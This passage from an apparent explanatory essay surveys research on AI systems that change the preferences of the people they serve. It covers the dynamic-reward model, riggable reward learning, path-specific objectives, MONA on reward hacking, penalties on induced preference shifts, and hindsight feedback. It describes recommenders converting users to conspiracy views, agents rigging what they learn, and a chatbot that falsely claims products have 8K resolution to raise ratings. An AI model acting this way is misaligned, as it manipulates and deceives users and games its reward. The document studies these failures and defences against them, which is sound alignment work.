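| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |

With one or two steps, the system should leave Bob alone. With three or more, converting him earns more, and the gap grows by 90 with each further step. After ten steps, converting him earns a total of 800, compared with 100 for leaving him alone.

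These totals treat the two Bobs' scores as points on a common scale. The scores can measure how much each Bob cares only if their size doesn't depend on what it would take to win. Someone who trusts the scale might say that if the original Bob minded enough, he would have scored the first exposure below −800, the threshold for preventing his conversion over ten steps. But the changed Bob could then raise his own scores to restore the incentive, the original Bob could lower his again, and the process would never end.

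Scoring each moment by the person living through it can even override a preference that both selves share. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person's original self scores inaction 5 and influence 0, while her changed self scores them 25 and 20, so both prefer inaction at every step. Over three steps, inaction scores 15 in total, but influencing her twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the changed self gives both options higher scores. Carroll and colleagues think a system should respect what the selves agree on. Bykvist's proposal to score each life by the self who lives it, however, would count the changed person as better off, provided the two selves' scores share a scale.

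### Why recording the preferences leaves the choice open

An engineer might try to solve the problem by treating Bob's preferences as part of the state of the world. The state would then be the pair (*s*, θ), and a single reward function could depend on both. This would let the system distinguish the original Bob from the changed one at every step.

But someone still has to write that reward function. When an exposure changes Bob, his evaluative states before and after the step give conflicting judgments of whether it was good. The engineer could use the state before the step, which gives the totals in the table above. She could also use the state after it, or the one Bob had at the start. Carroll and colleagues prove that once she has chosen a way to score whole histories, she can rewrite the problem as an ordinary decision process by including the history in the state. Because this works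 for any scoring she chooses, it doesn't determine which of Bob's evaluative states she should use.

A rule that looks only at scores and transitions can't distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Diana is tired and scrolling, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. When tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energised, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, even for times when she is tired. Bob's scores and transitions are the same, but many people who would protect him from the videos would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana.

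One could object that the model omits whatever distinguishes the cases, such as whether the system misled anyone. That is plausible, and a test of legitimate change would check for such factors. Carroll and colleagues reply that eliciting and representing everything relevant will be very hard in practice. They also point out that a general-purpose system will encounter cases like Bob's and cases like Diana's, so a developer can't pick a formula to suit each one.

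### Eight objectives

The table lists each objective with the argument for it. Where an objective is a sum, Σ runs over steps 0 to *n* − 1, and the best policy maximises the sum's expected value.

| Objective | What the best policy achieves | Reasoning behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Highest Σ *r*(θₜ, *t*) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it |
| Final reward | Highest Σ *r*(θₙ, *t*) | People judge best in hindsight |
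| Initial reward | Highest Σ *r*(θ₀, *t*) | If later preferences don't count, the system gains nothing by changing them |
| Natural-shift reward | Highest Σ *r*(θ, *t*), with each θ weighted at each step by its probability under inaction | Preferences develop anyway, so use the ones people would have had without the system |
| Constrained real-time reward | Highest Σ *r*(θₜ, *t*) among policies that leave the course of preferences as it would be under inaction | Real-time reward is safe once influence is impossible |
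| Myopic reward | Highest *r*(θₜ, *t*) at the current step alone | A system that ignores the future can't profit from changing later ratings |
| Privileged reward | Highest Σ *r*(θ\*, *t*) for one chosen θ\* | One point of view is the correct one |
| ParetoUD | V(π, θ) ≥ V(π₀, θ) for every θ, with no further gain possible for one θ except at a cost to another | Nobody's point of view should count the system's existence as a loss |

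Several of these correspond to answers philosophers have given to the same question about people. Using the initial reward gives authority to the earlier self, and using the final reward gives it to the later one. ParetoUD is a version of the unanimity rule. Coherent extrapolated volition is a privileged reward whose θ\* no actual person can reach.

Final reward gives a system the most freedom to influence people. In Bob's case it favours conversion even with a single step, because Bob, once converted, scores that step at 100, whereas inaction would have scored 10. The idea that people judge best in hindsight depends on their having learned something over time, but here the system chose what they learned.

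A version of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked shows how a robot can change a person's preferences without persuading her. The robot and a human player make soup together, and each soup requires three onion deliveries and one plate delivery. Besides the game's own score, the player gets θ points of enjoyment per onion and 1 − θ per plate, so a soup gives her 1 point if θ is 0 and 3 if θ is 1. Each onion she delivers moves θ halfway to 1. If she starts at 0, she enjoys delivering only plates, but under real-time reward the robot has an incentive to stand in front of the plates until she starts delivering onions and comes to like them. Under initial reward, it has an incentive to keep her away from the onions, even when delivering one would raise the score, because she would deliver fewer plates if she came to like onions.

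### The poet who got what he wanted

Initial reward, which judges outcomes by a person's original preferences, looks like the safest of the simple options because making the person easier to please doesn't raise the total. Serving those preferences can still change the person, though.

Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. The best policy according to his initial preferences is to push him into poetry and keep encouraging him for as long as the interaction lasts. Once he is living as a poet, he will dislike it and score each step at −10, but an objective based on his initial preferences excludes those scores. That objective creates an incentive to change Derek's preferences because the life he most wanted happens to make people dislike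 it.

Their dehydration example is less plausible but has the same structure. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for, which gives him a score of −1. If the system frightens him about dehydration until he aims for three, he will drink two. This scores a perfect 0 by his original preferences but −5 by his new ones, since he is anxious and still missing his target. A larger penalty for anxiety in the example could make Charlie arbitrarily unhappy without changing which action is best under initial reward.

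The same objective also produces lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, the best policy under that objective keeps him one, and converts him again if he stops believing. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial preferences might encourage unhealthy habits of thought that he endorses at first and would otherwise have come to question. Learning the preferences again every few months may not help, because someone the system has kept in one state of mind will ask to stay in it.

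Natural-shift reward is meant to avoid this by using the preferences people would have developed on their own. It lets the patient's doubts count when they would have arisen anyway, but it rules out using the chatbot to help him reach better preferences than he would have reached alone. It also fails for Derek. Without the system, he would have kept dreaming of writing poetry without writing any, so his natural preferences are the ambitious ones, and a system serving them should still push him.

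An AI that maximizes real-time reward leaves Derek alone, because his misery as a poet would lower the total, but it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because his satisfaction as one would raise it. So neither objective is the more cautious one in both cases.

### Looking less far ahead

Since converting Bob only becomes worthwhile from the third step, a developer might have the system plan no more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues find that researchers have disagreed about whether shorter horizons reduce or increase influence, and show that both can happen. A longer horizon lets a system discover influence that takes many steps, and leaves more time for the gains from influence to outweigh the initial loss. But it can also discourage influence, because the system takes into account later harms that a shorter horizon would leave out.

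Clickbait is an example of a hidden harm. Suppose a trusting reader scores a clickbait headline at 3 and ordinary news at 2. After falling for clickbait once, she becomes disillusioned and from then on scores news at 1 and clickbait at 0. (The numbers are invented, but the structure follows the example in the paper.) A system that looks one step ahead shows her clickbait first, because 3 is more than 2. It then shows her news, and after ten items the total is 3 + 9 × 1 = 12. A system that always looks at least two steps ahead sticks to news, for a total of 10 × 2 = 20.

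The short-sighted system has changed the reader, although its objective does not refer to her future. If the longer-sighted system optimizes over exactly ten items, its best strategy is to show news nine times and then clickbait, for a total score of 21, because her disillusionment comes after the last item is scored. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Longer horizons have their own danger, which Carroll and colleagues state as a theorem about real-time reward. It applies to a simple class of cases in which the numbers of states and actions are finite and nothing happens by chance. The person has two possible evaluative states and begins in the original one. She changes only if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach, and she can't change back. The condition is

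(long-run average reward per step of some policy after the change) − (best long-run average without the change) > ε,

for some positive ε. If it holds, then once the horizon is long enough, every best policy under real-time reward changes her.

The proof works because the loss from changing someone's preferences is fixed, while the benefit keeps growing. If the change loses 5,000 points once and then gains 1 point at every step, the gains exceed the loss after 5,000 steps. A stronger objection from the original self therefore only delays the point at which the gains exceed the loss. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, because inaction changes him back, but the arithmetic is similar. It also doesn't cover influence whose benefits fade, because its condition concerns long-run averages.

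When the benefits do fade, influence may outscore inaction only at medium horizons. In another worked example, inaction scores 1 per step, while influencing the person scores −10 at each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Over five steps, influence totals 4 and inaction 5. Over six, influence totals 10 and inaction 6. Influence stays ahead up to fifteen steps, but at sixteen inaction leads again, 16 to 15. A developer who lengthened the horizon to get rid of clickbait could reach a range where the system scores higher by cultivating a compulsive habit.

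It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A recommender may choose one video at a time but rank the candidates by how long each is likely to keep the viewer watching in that session. How long she keeps watching depends on the videos that come next, which the recommender also chooses. If the company keeps retraining on data from the latest version, each round improves the policy a little, much as an explicit long-term planner would. Carroll and colleagues argue that with accurate enough predictions, the recommender converges on the policy a long-term planner would find. They add that imperfect predictions and changing audiences may weaken this effect in practice.

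### Only changes that no self rejects

The next table shows what the best policies do in the three main examples, starting from the person's original preferences and with enough steps for influence to be worthwhile. In the example of the reader, showing ordinary news counts as inaction.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | The reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, with clickbait at the last step |
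| Final | Convert him | Push him into poetry until the last step | News |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural-shift | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Privileged, using the original preferences | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait |
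| Privileged, using the changed preferences | Convert him | Leave him alone | News |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid the bad result in all three cases, but only by producing the outcome that would have occurred without the system. Privileged reward gets all three right if the developer may choose a different self each time, but the developer must then decide separately for each case which self's preferences should count.

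The constraint in constrained real-time reward forbids good influence along with bad. A tutor that left each student's interests exactly as they would have been without it could teach very little, and changing how a patient sees things may be the purpose of a therapy chatbot. ParetoUD is more permissive. It allows a system to change someone as long as she would rate the result at least as highly as inaction from every evaluative state she could reach, a condition Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability (UD). Among the policies that meet this condition, the system must pick one to which no other is better for one of her possible selves without being worse for another.

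In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and a system could encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. As a cook, Taylor would prefer cooking, and as a teacher, teaching, but both possible future selves agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD permits encouraging either career. Because it compares scores only within each self, it can't rank the two careers, so whoever breaks the tie makes the choice.

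Disagreement usually leaves the system fewer options than this. The original Bob rejects exposure, so only inaction passes. ParetoUD also counts the preferences of every self the system could create, including selves it never will. If the system could show Bob a cooking video that leaves his preferences alone, the original Bob would score the video at 20 and doing nothing at 10, while the conspiracy theorist would score them at −120 and −100. ParetoUD forbids the video because the conspiracy theorist would object, even though he will exist only if the system creates him. If the system could not convert Bob, there would be no objection. A more persuasive system has more possible selves to satisfy, so it may be permitted to do less. That might be a sensible precaution in general, but it is a strange reason to forbid a video that would not change Bob's preferences.

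ParetoUD can also be too permissive. It allows the system to frighten Charlie about dehydration. Whether he aims for two, three or four units, he would rather drink two than one, so every self prefers the result to inaction. Yet the score he experiences falls from −1 to −5. The anxiety never counts against the policy because each self compares two amounts of water with its own level of anxiety held fixed. Pettigrew's unhappy parent is in the same position, since that adoption also passes the unanimity rule. Carroll and colleagues mark Charlie's case as hard to assess. It seems to me a failure, since their guarantee that no self will lose doesn't prevent Charlie from moving from a contented self to an anxious one.

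### What present training resembles

Developers don't usually choose among these objectives by name, but Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble some of them. They present these matches as informal interpretations that depend on simplifying assumptions.

The clearest match is recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning. Their reward is usually engagement, such as clicks, which reflects the preferences users have at the time, so adding it up over time resembles real-time reward.

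Training language models on human feedback is harder to classify. If we count each fragment of text the model produces as a step, the training resembles final reward, because the rating reflects the rater's state of mind after reading the whole response. If we count the whole response as one step, it resembles myopic reward. Adding up thumbs-up ratings given after each turn of a conversation would resemble real-time reward, while using one rating at the end would resemble final reward. Learning a user's preferences at the outset and then training on long simulated conversations would come close to initial reward.

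These matches hold only if the system's information reveals the person's evaluative state, different people change in the same ways, and training covers the situations that come up later. Real training meets none of these conditions fully. The rater is often not the user, and then the direct incentive is to influence the rater. If the conditions fail, the learned reward is a mixture of many people's judgements at many times. Carroll and colleagues compare this to a privileged reward whose θ\* nobody chose. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly notes that people's preferences drift constantly, while a preference model compresses them, at best, into a single scale.

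The matches show which incentives a method would create if it worked as idealised. Finding out whether real systems have learned to act on such incentives requires evidence from the systems themselves.

### What counts as doing nothing

Four of the model's main ideas (the definition of influence, natural-shift reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD) depend on the inaction baseline. Inaction is easy to imagine for Mara's adviser, which can keep quiet, but harder for a recommender, which has to put something at the top of the page. Researchers who study how social media platforms amplify content have compared the platforms with chronological feeds, random recommendations, other recommenders and having no platform at all.

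The choice of what counts as inaction can reverse ParetoUD's recommendation. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary, and ParetoUD recommends news. But suppose the site has always run clickbait, and we treat that as inaction instead. Clickbait scores higher than news at every step by the trusting reader's preferences, so she vetoes any switch to news and ParetoUD leaves the clickbait in place. The unanimity test therefore favours whatever the developer has labelled as inaction. Carroll and colleagues advise more caution about influence where the baseline is hard to define, which is reasonable but doesn't help a developer who has to define one.

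The model also assumes that we know every evaluative state a person could reach and how she would get there. To learn this for Mara, a developer could study many people with different tastes, including some who had already moved to farms, and assume that people in the same state of mind change in the same ways. Carroll and colleagues say the assumption of full knowledge strengthens their conclusion, because choosing an objective remains difficult even with that knowledge. In practice, trying to learn people's preferences may also change them. Keswani and colleagues consider presenting more scenarios to people whose moral preferences are not yet well formed, and waiting until they are. In the dynamic-reward model, presenting the scenarios is an action that may help form those preferences.

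### Preferences about being influenced

Bob's reward functions score what the system does. They can't directly score a change from one reward function to another, so Bob can't say "argue with me if you like, but don't wear me down". He can only give a low score to particular actions, such as showing him a video. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting reward functions score such changes, which would allow people to state meta-preferences explicitly.

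Kanwal and Tran (2026) take up that suggestion in *Constructive Alignment*. They think ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, and they treat alignment as a problem of controlling how preferences develop. They replace a single evaluative state with four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. They argue that a person's preferences should develop in ways that are coherent, reflectively endorsed, well informed, protected from manipulation, and empowering when the future is uncertain. One of their explicit meta-preferences limits how far a system may move someone from where a baseline policy would have left her.

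The layers would help with some cases. If a week of adverts made Mara crave a farmhouse breakfast but left her identity and values alone, a layered model could record a small change, whereas a single θ might suggest a new person. A limit on influence would also let a system do more than ParetoUD allows, since it could make modest changes that some possible self would reject. But measuring that limit from a baseline raises the same problem of defining inaction, and reflective endorsement depends on what the person experiences before she reflects. Diana's tiredness and her wish to be fit might belong to different layers, but someone would still have to decide how much a trainer may override one for the other.

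Meta-preferences can also change, so we would have to specify whether Bob's original limits or his current ones apply. This is the same choice as the one between initial and real-time reward, but applied to meta-preferences.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies the dynamic-reward model's problem to whole societies. Personalised assistants target a user's currently inferred preferences, so an assistant that adheres to them strongly will fit less and less well as her society changes. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that their model could be adapted by letting θ stand for a group's combined preferences. Inaction would then be even harder to define, because the baseline would have to describe how a society's norms would have developed if millions of people had never used the assistants.

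## Removing or limiting an AI system's incentive to change preferences

Each of the eight objectives in the dynamic-reward model gives a bad or useless result in at least one case. Developers who can't decide whose preferences a system should serve might still be able to remove its incentive to change them, or limit how far it may change them. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this since 2020. All of them require normative choices, though some of those choices are easier than deciding which Mara is right.

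### Learning that the learner can steer

A system that acts while it is still learning what people want may be able to choose what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who can ask only one parent for career advice and treats the answer as final. If the answer is "banker", the child adopts a reward function that will yield a reward of 10. If it is "doctor", the reward will be only 1, because the example assumes that success is easier in banking.

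Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". A child who wants the highest reward will ask the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer, so by choosing whom to ask, the child has chosen the career.

Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that would prevent this. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's behaviour makes no difference, on average, to the reward function it ends up with:

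E[*R* | π] = E[*R* | π′] for any two policies π and π′,

where *R* is the reward function the agent ends up with. The same must hold from any later point in the interaction. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine how likely each reward function is to be the correct one, and the agent's actions only provide evidence about those facts:

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | μ) P(μ | *h*).

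Here *h* is the complete history of what the agent did and observed, and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. Whether the child's process has either property depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| The child's belief | Average result of asking the mother | Average result of asking the father | The process is |
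|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other would say | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

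In the first row, the parents' shared view is a fact that the child can learn from either of them. In the second row, the parents may disagree. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother makes banking certainly correct, while asking the father makes medicine certainly correct. No fact about the world could make both answers correct, so the child's choice of parent helps determine the result, even though neither parent is a better choice in advance.

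An agent can exploit such a process, as a chess example shows. A coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Swapping leaves the chance of a reward for a white win at one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent's best policy is to swap the rewards and lose. Similarly, an adviser could choose which people come to love cities and which come to love farms without changing the proportion of each.

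Riggable processes can also lead an agent to choose something worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother loses the child one point under either reward function. The child still asks her, because doing so scores 9 (10 − 1) under the banker reward function, while asking the father scores only 1 under the doctor reward function. Yet both functions rate asking the father higher, at 10 against 9 for the banker function and 1 against 0 for the doctor function. The dynamic-reward model has an example with the same structure, in which a system influences someone although both her selves prefer inaction. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes such a choice, and that any riggable process would lead to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

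A partial converse also holds. If we allow enough possible environments, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average results and so the same best policy. But the counterpart may use reward functions that nobody wanted. For example, if both parents in the second row would say "banker", the counterpart uses one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

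### Using the answer the person would have given

Basing the reward on what would have happened under a fixed policy can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. If an agent must maximise the reward that someone will write in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. If it must instead maximise the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, writing in the envelope doesn't affect that reward.

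The researchers tested the idea on a small grid. Money lies one square north of the robot's starting point, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. The money is worth 10 under the banker reward function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor reward function, and each move subtracts 0.1. A standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches, and gives the two reward functions equal weight if it asks neither. A counterfactual agent uses the answer it would have received by walking straight to the mother. The researchers trained both agents by trial and error, running each set-up 1,000 times, and treated the mother's answer as correct.

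| Parents' answers | Standard agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward | What the standard agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 | Asks the mother, although her answer is predictable |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 | Asks nobody and takes the money |
| Each equally likely to say either | 2.45 | 5.0 | Asks the father, who is nearer |
| The same answer, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | Asks the father, who is nearer |

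The second row seems the most worrying for systems that learn from people. As long as the standard agent asks nobody, it can count half of the banker's 10 and give itself 4.9. Either parent would tell it to become a doctor, so it asks neither. An adviser trained this way might never ask Mara whether she wants to hear more about farms.

The counterfactual agent does well partly because the experimenters stipulated that the mother is right. If the default policy had sent the robot west, the father's answer would have been the standard. For a person whose preferences can change, the designers would have to choose a default policy and defend the preferences it leads to. Using the preferences Mara would have had without the adviser resembles natural-shift reward, which pushes Derek into poetry. An uninfluenceable process also needs some fact that makes one reward function correct, and it is doubtful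 that such a fact exists when the change is self-endorsing.

Armstrong and colleagues also point out that if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence those people. Designers would therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This gives some protection against manipulation but risks lock-in, since a later correction counts only if the designers allowed for it at the start.

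### Giving no credit for changed preferences

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats this remedy as one case of a more general method. A designer marks part of the situation as "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Preferences are a natural candidate, since few people would want to write down which preferences users ought to have. Training then rewards the system only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part.

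Let *U*(*a*, *Z*) be the total reward from action *a* when the person's preferences are *Z*, and let *Z*(*a*) be the preferences she would have after that action. An ordinary system chooses *a* to maximise

E[*U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*))].

A path-specific objective replaces her changed preferences with those she would have had after a default action *ā*:

E[*U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*))].

Suppose Mara's adviser can persuade her to rate farm life at 8. If the adviser keeps quiet, she rates city life at 7, so the ordinary objective favours persuasion. If silence is the default action, the path-specific objective scores the farm by her city tastes, at 4, and favours silence. The adviser could still change her tastes, but doing so would not raise its score.

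Farquhar and colleagues use diagrams in which arrows show what affects what. A system can have an incentive to control a person's preferences only if arrows lead from its action to those preferences and from them to its reward. Their method removes the arrow from the action to the preferences in the model used to score the system, although the action still affects the person's preferences in the real world.

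In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A path-specific agent scores its options as if the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long one. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, even through the agent's own random error, the agent takes the short path.

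Farquhar and colleagues think we often want this kind of adaptation. It is more debatable for preferences. A recommender with no incentive to convert Bob to conspiracy theories might still convert him by accident, then show him conspiracy videos because he now likes them. If the designers update the default to his present preferences at every decision, each accidental change will become the new starting point.

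#### Slower drift in a simulated recommender

They also tested the method on a simulated recommender from earlier work by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article. Clicking on an article made users more likely to return, and seeing a topic made them more interested in it. At regular intervals, copies of the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful. This process favours recommenders that make their users' tastes more predictable.

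The researchers marked users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought it acceptable to earn loyalty through good service. They then chose which recommenders to copy by scoring them against one of three estimates of what users' preferences would otherwise have been:

- the preferences users had at the start;
- the preferences they would have had with random recommendations;
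- the preferences given by a simple rule, under which each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more attractive at every step.

Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences by a similar amount, though the version based on random recommendations did slightly better. The recommenders remained about as accurate, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

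Removing the incentive to change preferences reduced preference drift but did not eliminate it. Users in the simulation grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even a random recommender changed their preferences somewhat. Accurate recommenders changed them faster because they showed the same topics more often.

#### Harm as a side effect

The method is therefore safe only if unintended changes are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and compare it to a puzzle box, which opens when someone presses the right spots but survives careless handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because many influences already pull people in different directions. But they also imagine a user who is most interested in content that would radicalise him. A recommender could radicalise him just by predicting his interests well.

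The clickbait reader from the dynamic-reward model is a similar case, because her disillusionment is a side effect that an objective based on her original preferences leaves out. An example like this can show that a system is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues think stability is hard to prove.

Designers also have to decide what to mark as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. If they mark Mara's preferences as delicate, the adviser gets no credit for changing her mind with a good argument, but if they leave out her loyalty, it may make her dependent on the adviser. The calculation also depends on how she would rate farm life if she moved but kept her city tastes. When several steps are involved, experiments alone can't reveal this, so designers have to rely on a simulation or make further assumptions.

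*MONA* (2025) applies the same kind of causal analysis to reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to earn reward without doing what its designers intended. The paper's method rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval, which can take likely future consequences into account. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, but a theorem in the paper shows that an agent trained this way has an incentive to control only the state, reward and approval for its current step. An adviser trained like this would gain nothing by cultivating a taste over fifty conversations to earn more reward in the fifty-first. It could still gain by winning over the overseer within a single step, and someone would have to decide whose approval should count.

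### Penalising predicted changes

Another approach is to estimate, before releasing a system, how it would change people's preferences, and train it to avoid the changes that cause concern. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed this for recommenders in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

Their method starts from records of what users saw and what they chose. Nobody can observe the preferences behind these choices, so the researchers assume that users are more likely to choose items they value more. They train a neural network to infer each user's changing preferences from the records. They can then simulate the same users with a new recommender, feeding each simulated choice back into the network to predict the next.

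A prediction doesn't show whether a change is bad. Instead of defining bad changes, Carroll and colleagues define a few "safe shifts" that they are willing to trust, and penalise departures from them. One is no change at all. The other is whatever change would occur if the user saw random recommendations. At each step, the new recommender maximises

(value by present preferences) + ν₁ × (value by initial preferences) + ν₂ × (value by preferences under random recommendations),

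where "value" means how much the user would value the item she chose, and ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the two added terms. An item that only her altered tastes could make attractive scores well on the first term and badly on the others.

The researchers tested this on 1,000 simulated users, with equal weights on the three terms. The table shows the average totals. The first recommender planned only for the next choice, while the other two planned further ahead.

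| Value of the chosen items | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-sighted, no penalty | Long-sighted, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-sighted recommender did best when judged by the preferences users had at the time, but what users chose had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty raised the sum of the three measures from 6.33 to 16.05, which is unsurprising because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum. The penalty also reduced engagement by 30 per cent.

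These recommenders learned from the simulated users directly. A company would want to train on predicted users instead, to avoid experimenting on real ones. When Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders this way, the penalised recommender still scored much higher, by 15.52 to 3.36. Their prediction model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised one's score at 7.17, more than twice the true value.

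The simulation was also favourable to the method. The researchers designed it so that users with certain tastes were more predictable, which gave the recommender an incentive to change users' tastes. They acknowledge that real users' preferences probably change in more complex ways, and that the results might not carry over.

Even with perfect predictions, a penalty discourages influence without ruling it out. Mara's case shows how far an adviser would have to change her tastes to outweigh the penalty, if we assume a common scale and that her tastes would stay the same without the adviser. With equal weights, staying in the city scores 7 + 7 + 7 = 21. If persuasion makes her rate farm life at *x*, moving scores *x* + 4 + 4. By this score, an adviser who can raise her rating only to 8 should leave her alone, but one who can raise it above 13 should persuade her. In general the threshold is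 7 + 3(ν₁ + ν₂), so heavier penalties raise it. They also make it harder for a music service to help someone like Daniel, who wanted to learn to love jazz.

The choice of safe shifts matters as much as the weights. Carroll and colleagues would ideally have used the preferences people would develop if they could take in all the available content. Nobody can do that, so they used random recommendations instead. In their simulation, random recommendations also moved users' tastes, in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders. Treating preferences formed under random recommendations as "natural" is therefore a substantive choice.

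### Feedback after the outcome

Ratings can also mislead when a person's preferences stay the same, because people often rate advice before seeing its results. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings rewards a system for making people too optimistic. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes people giving feedback on an unfinished course of action by imagining how it might continue and what the alternatives might have led to.

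Liang and colleagues propose showing evaluators the consequences of an AI adviser's advice before asking them to rate it. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so a language model simulates them. If the simulation leaves out what the adviser said to the user, the adviser can't make the simulated outcome look better by making false promises, even if the simulation contains errors.

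In one study, chatbots were trained to advise simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered the true value of the customers' decisions. One customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and this chatbot falsely claimed that two of the models had it. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings instead correctly said that none did.

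The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements. Utility was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirements and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one.

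| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' decisions to keep or return the product | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings were nearly the same, although one chatbot's customers were, on average, worse off for buying. This is good evidence that hindsight can correct a rating based on missing information. It doesn't show that hindsight can correct a rating from someone whose preferences have changed, because the experimenters told participants what to look for, such as an 8K television, so the chatbots couldn't persuade them to want something else.

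The theory has the same limit. Liang and colleagues compare the value a user expects after the conversation with the value the outcomes would actually have for that user. The two calculations use different beliefs about the outcomes but the same preferences. Suppose a chatbot persuades a customer to stop caring about resolution and start caring about the television's frame. He buys a 4K model, learns exactly what he has bought, and gives the chatbot five out of five. Hindsight has corrected any false beliefs he had about the television, but he is still judging it by the preferences the chatbot gave him. Mara's rating after two years on the farm has the same problem, and training on it would resemble maximizing final reward.

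A developer could get around this by simulating the farm's likely consequences and showing them to a version of Mara who had never spoken to the adviser. This would give her earlier self better information without first changing her tastes. But it would also give that earlier self authority over the later one, which risks locking in her old preferences. Developers would have to choose who sees the simulation, how far ahead it runs, and whether a person's later contentment counts as one of the outcomes.

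Hindsight can also be one-sided. In the study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase would never find out.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran would let a system change people's preferences within limits. Their framework, Constructive Alignment, has the system maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints that they call meta-preferences:

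- Inner coherence limits how much the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values conflict over the course of the interaction.
- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied she may be with what happened, judged by the preferences she has at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far the system may move her preferences from where they would otherwise have been.
- Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences don't grow, on average, from one step to the next.
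- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to keep more of her options open when it is less sure what she wants.

They write the first four as formulas and describe the last only in words. For bounded influence, let θₜ be the person's preferences at step *t*, π the system's policy and π₀ a baseline policy. The system's influence at that step is

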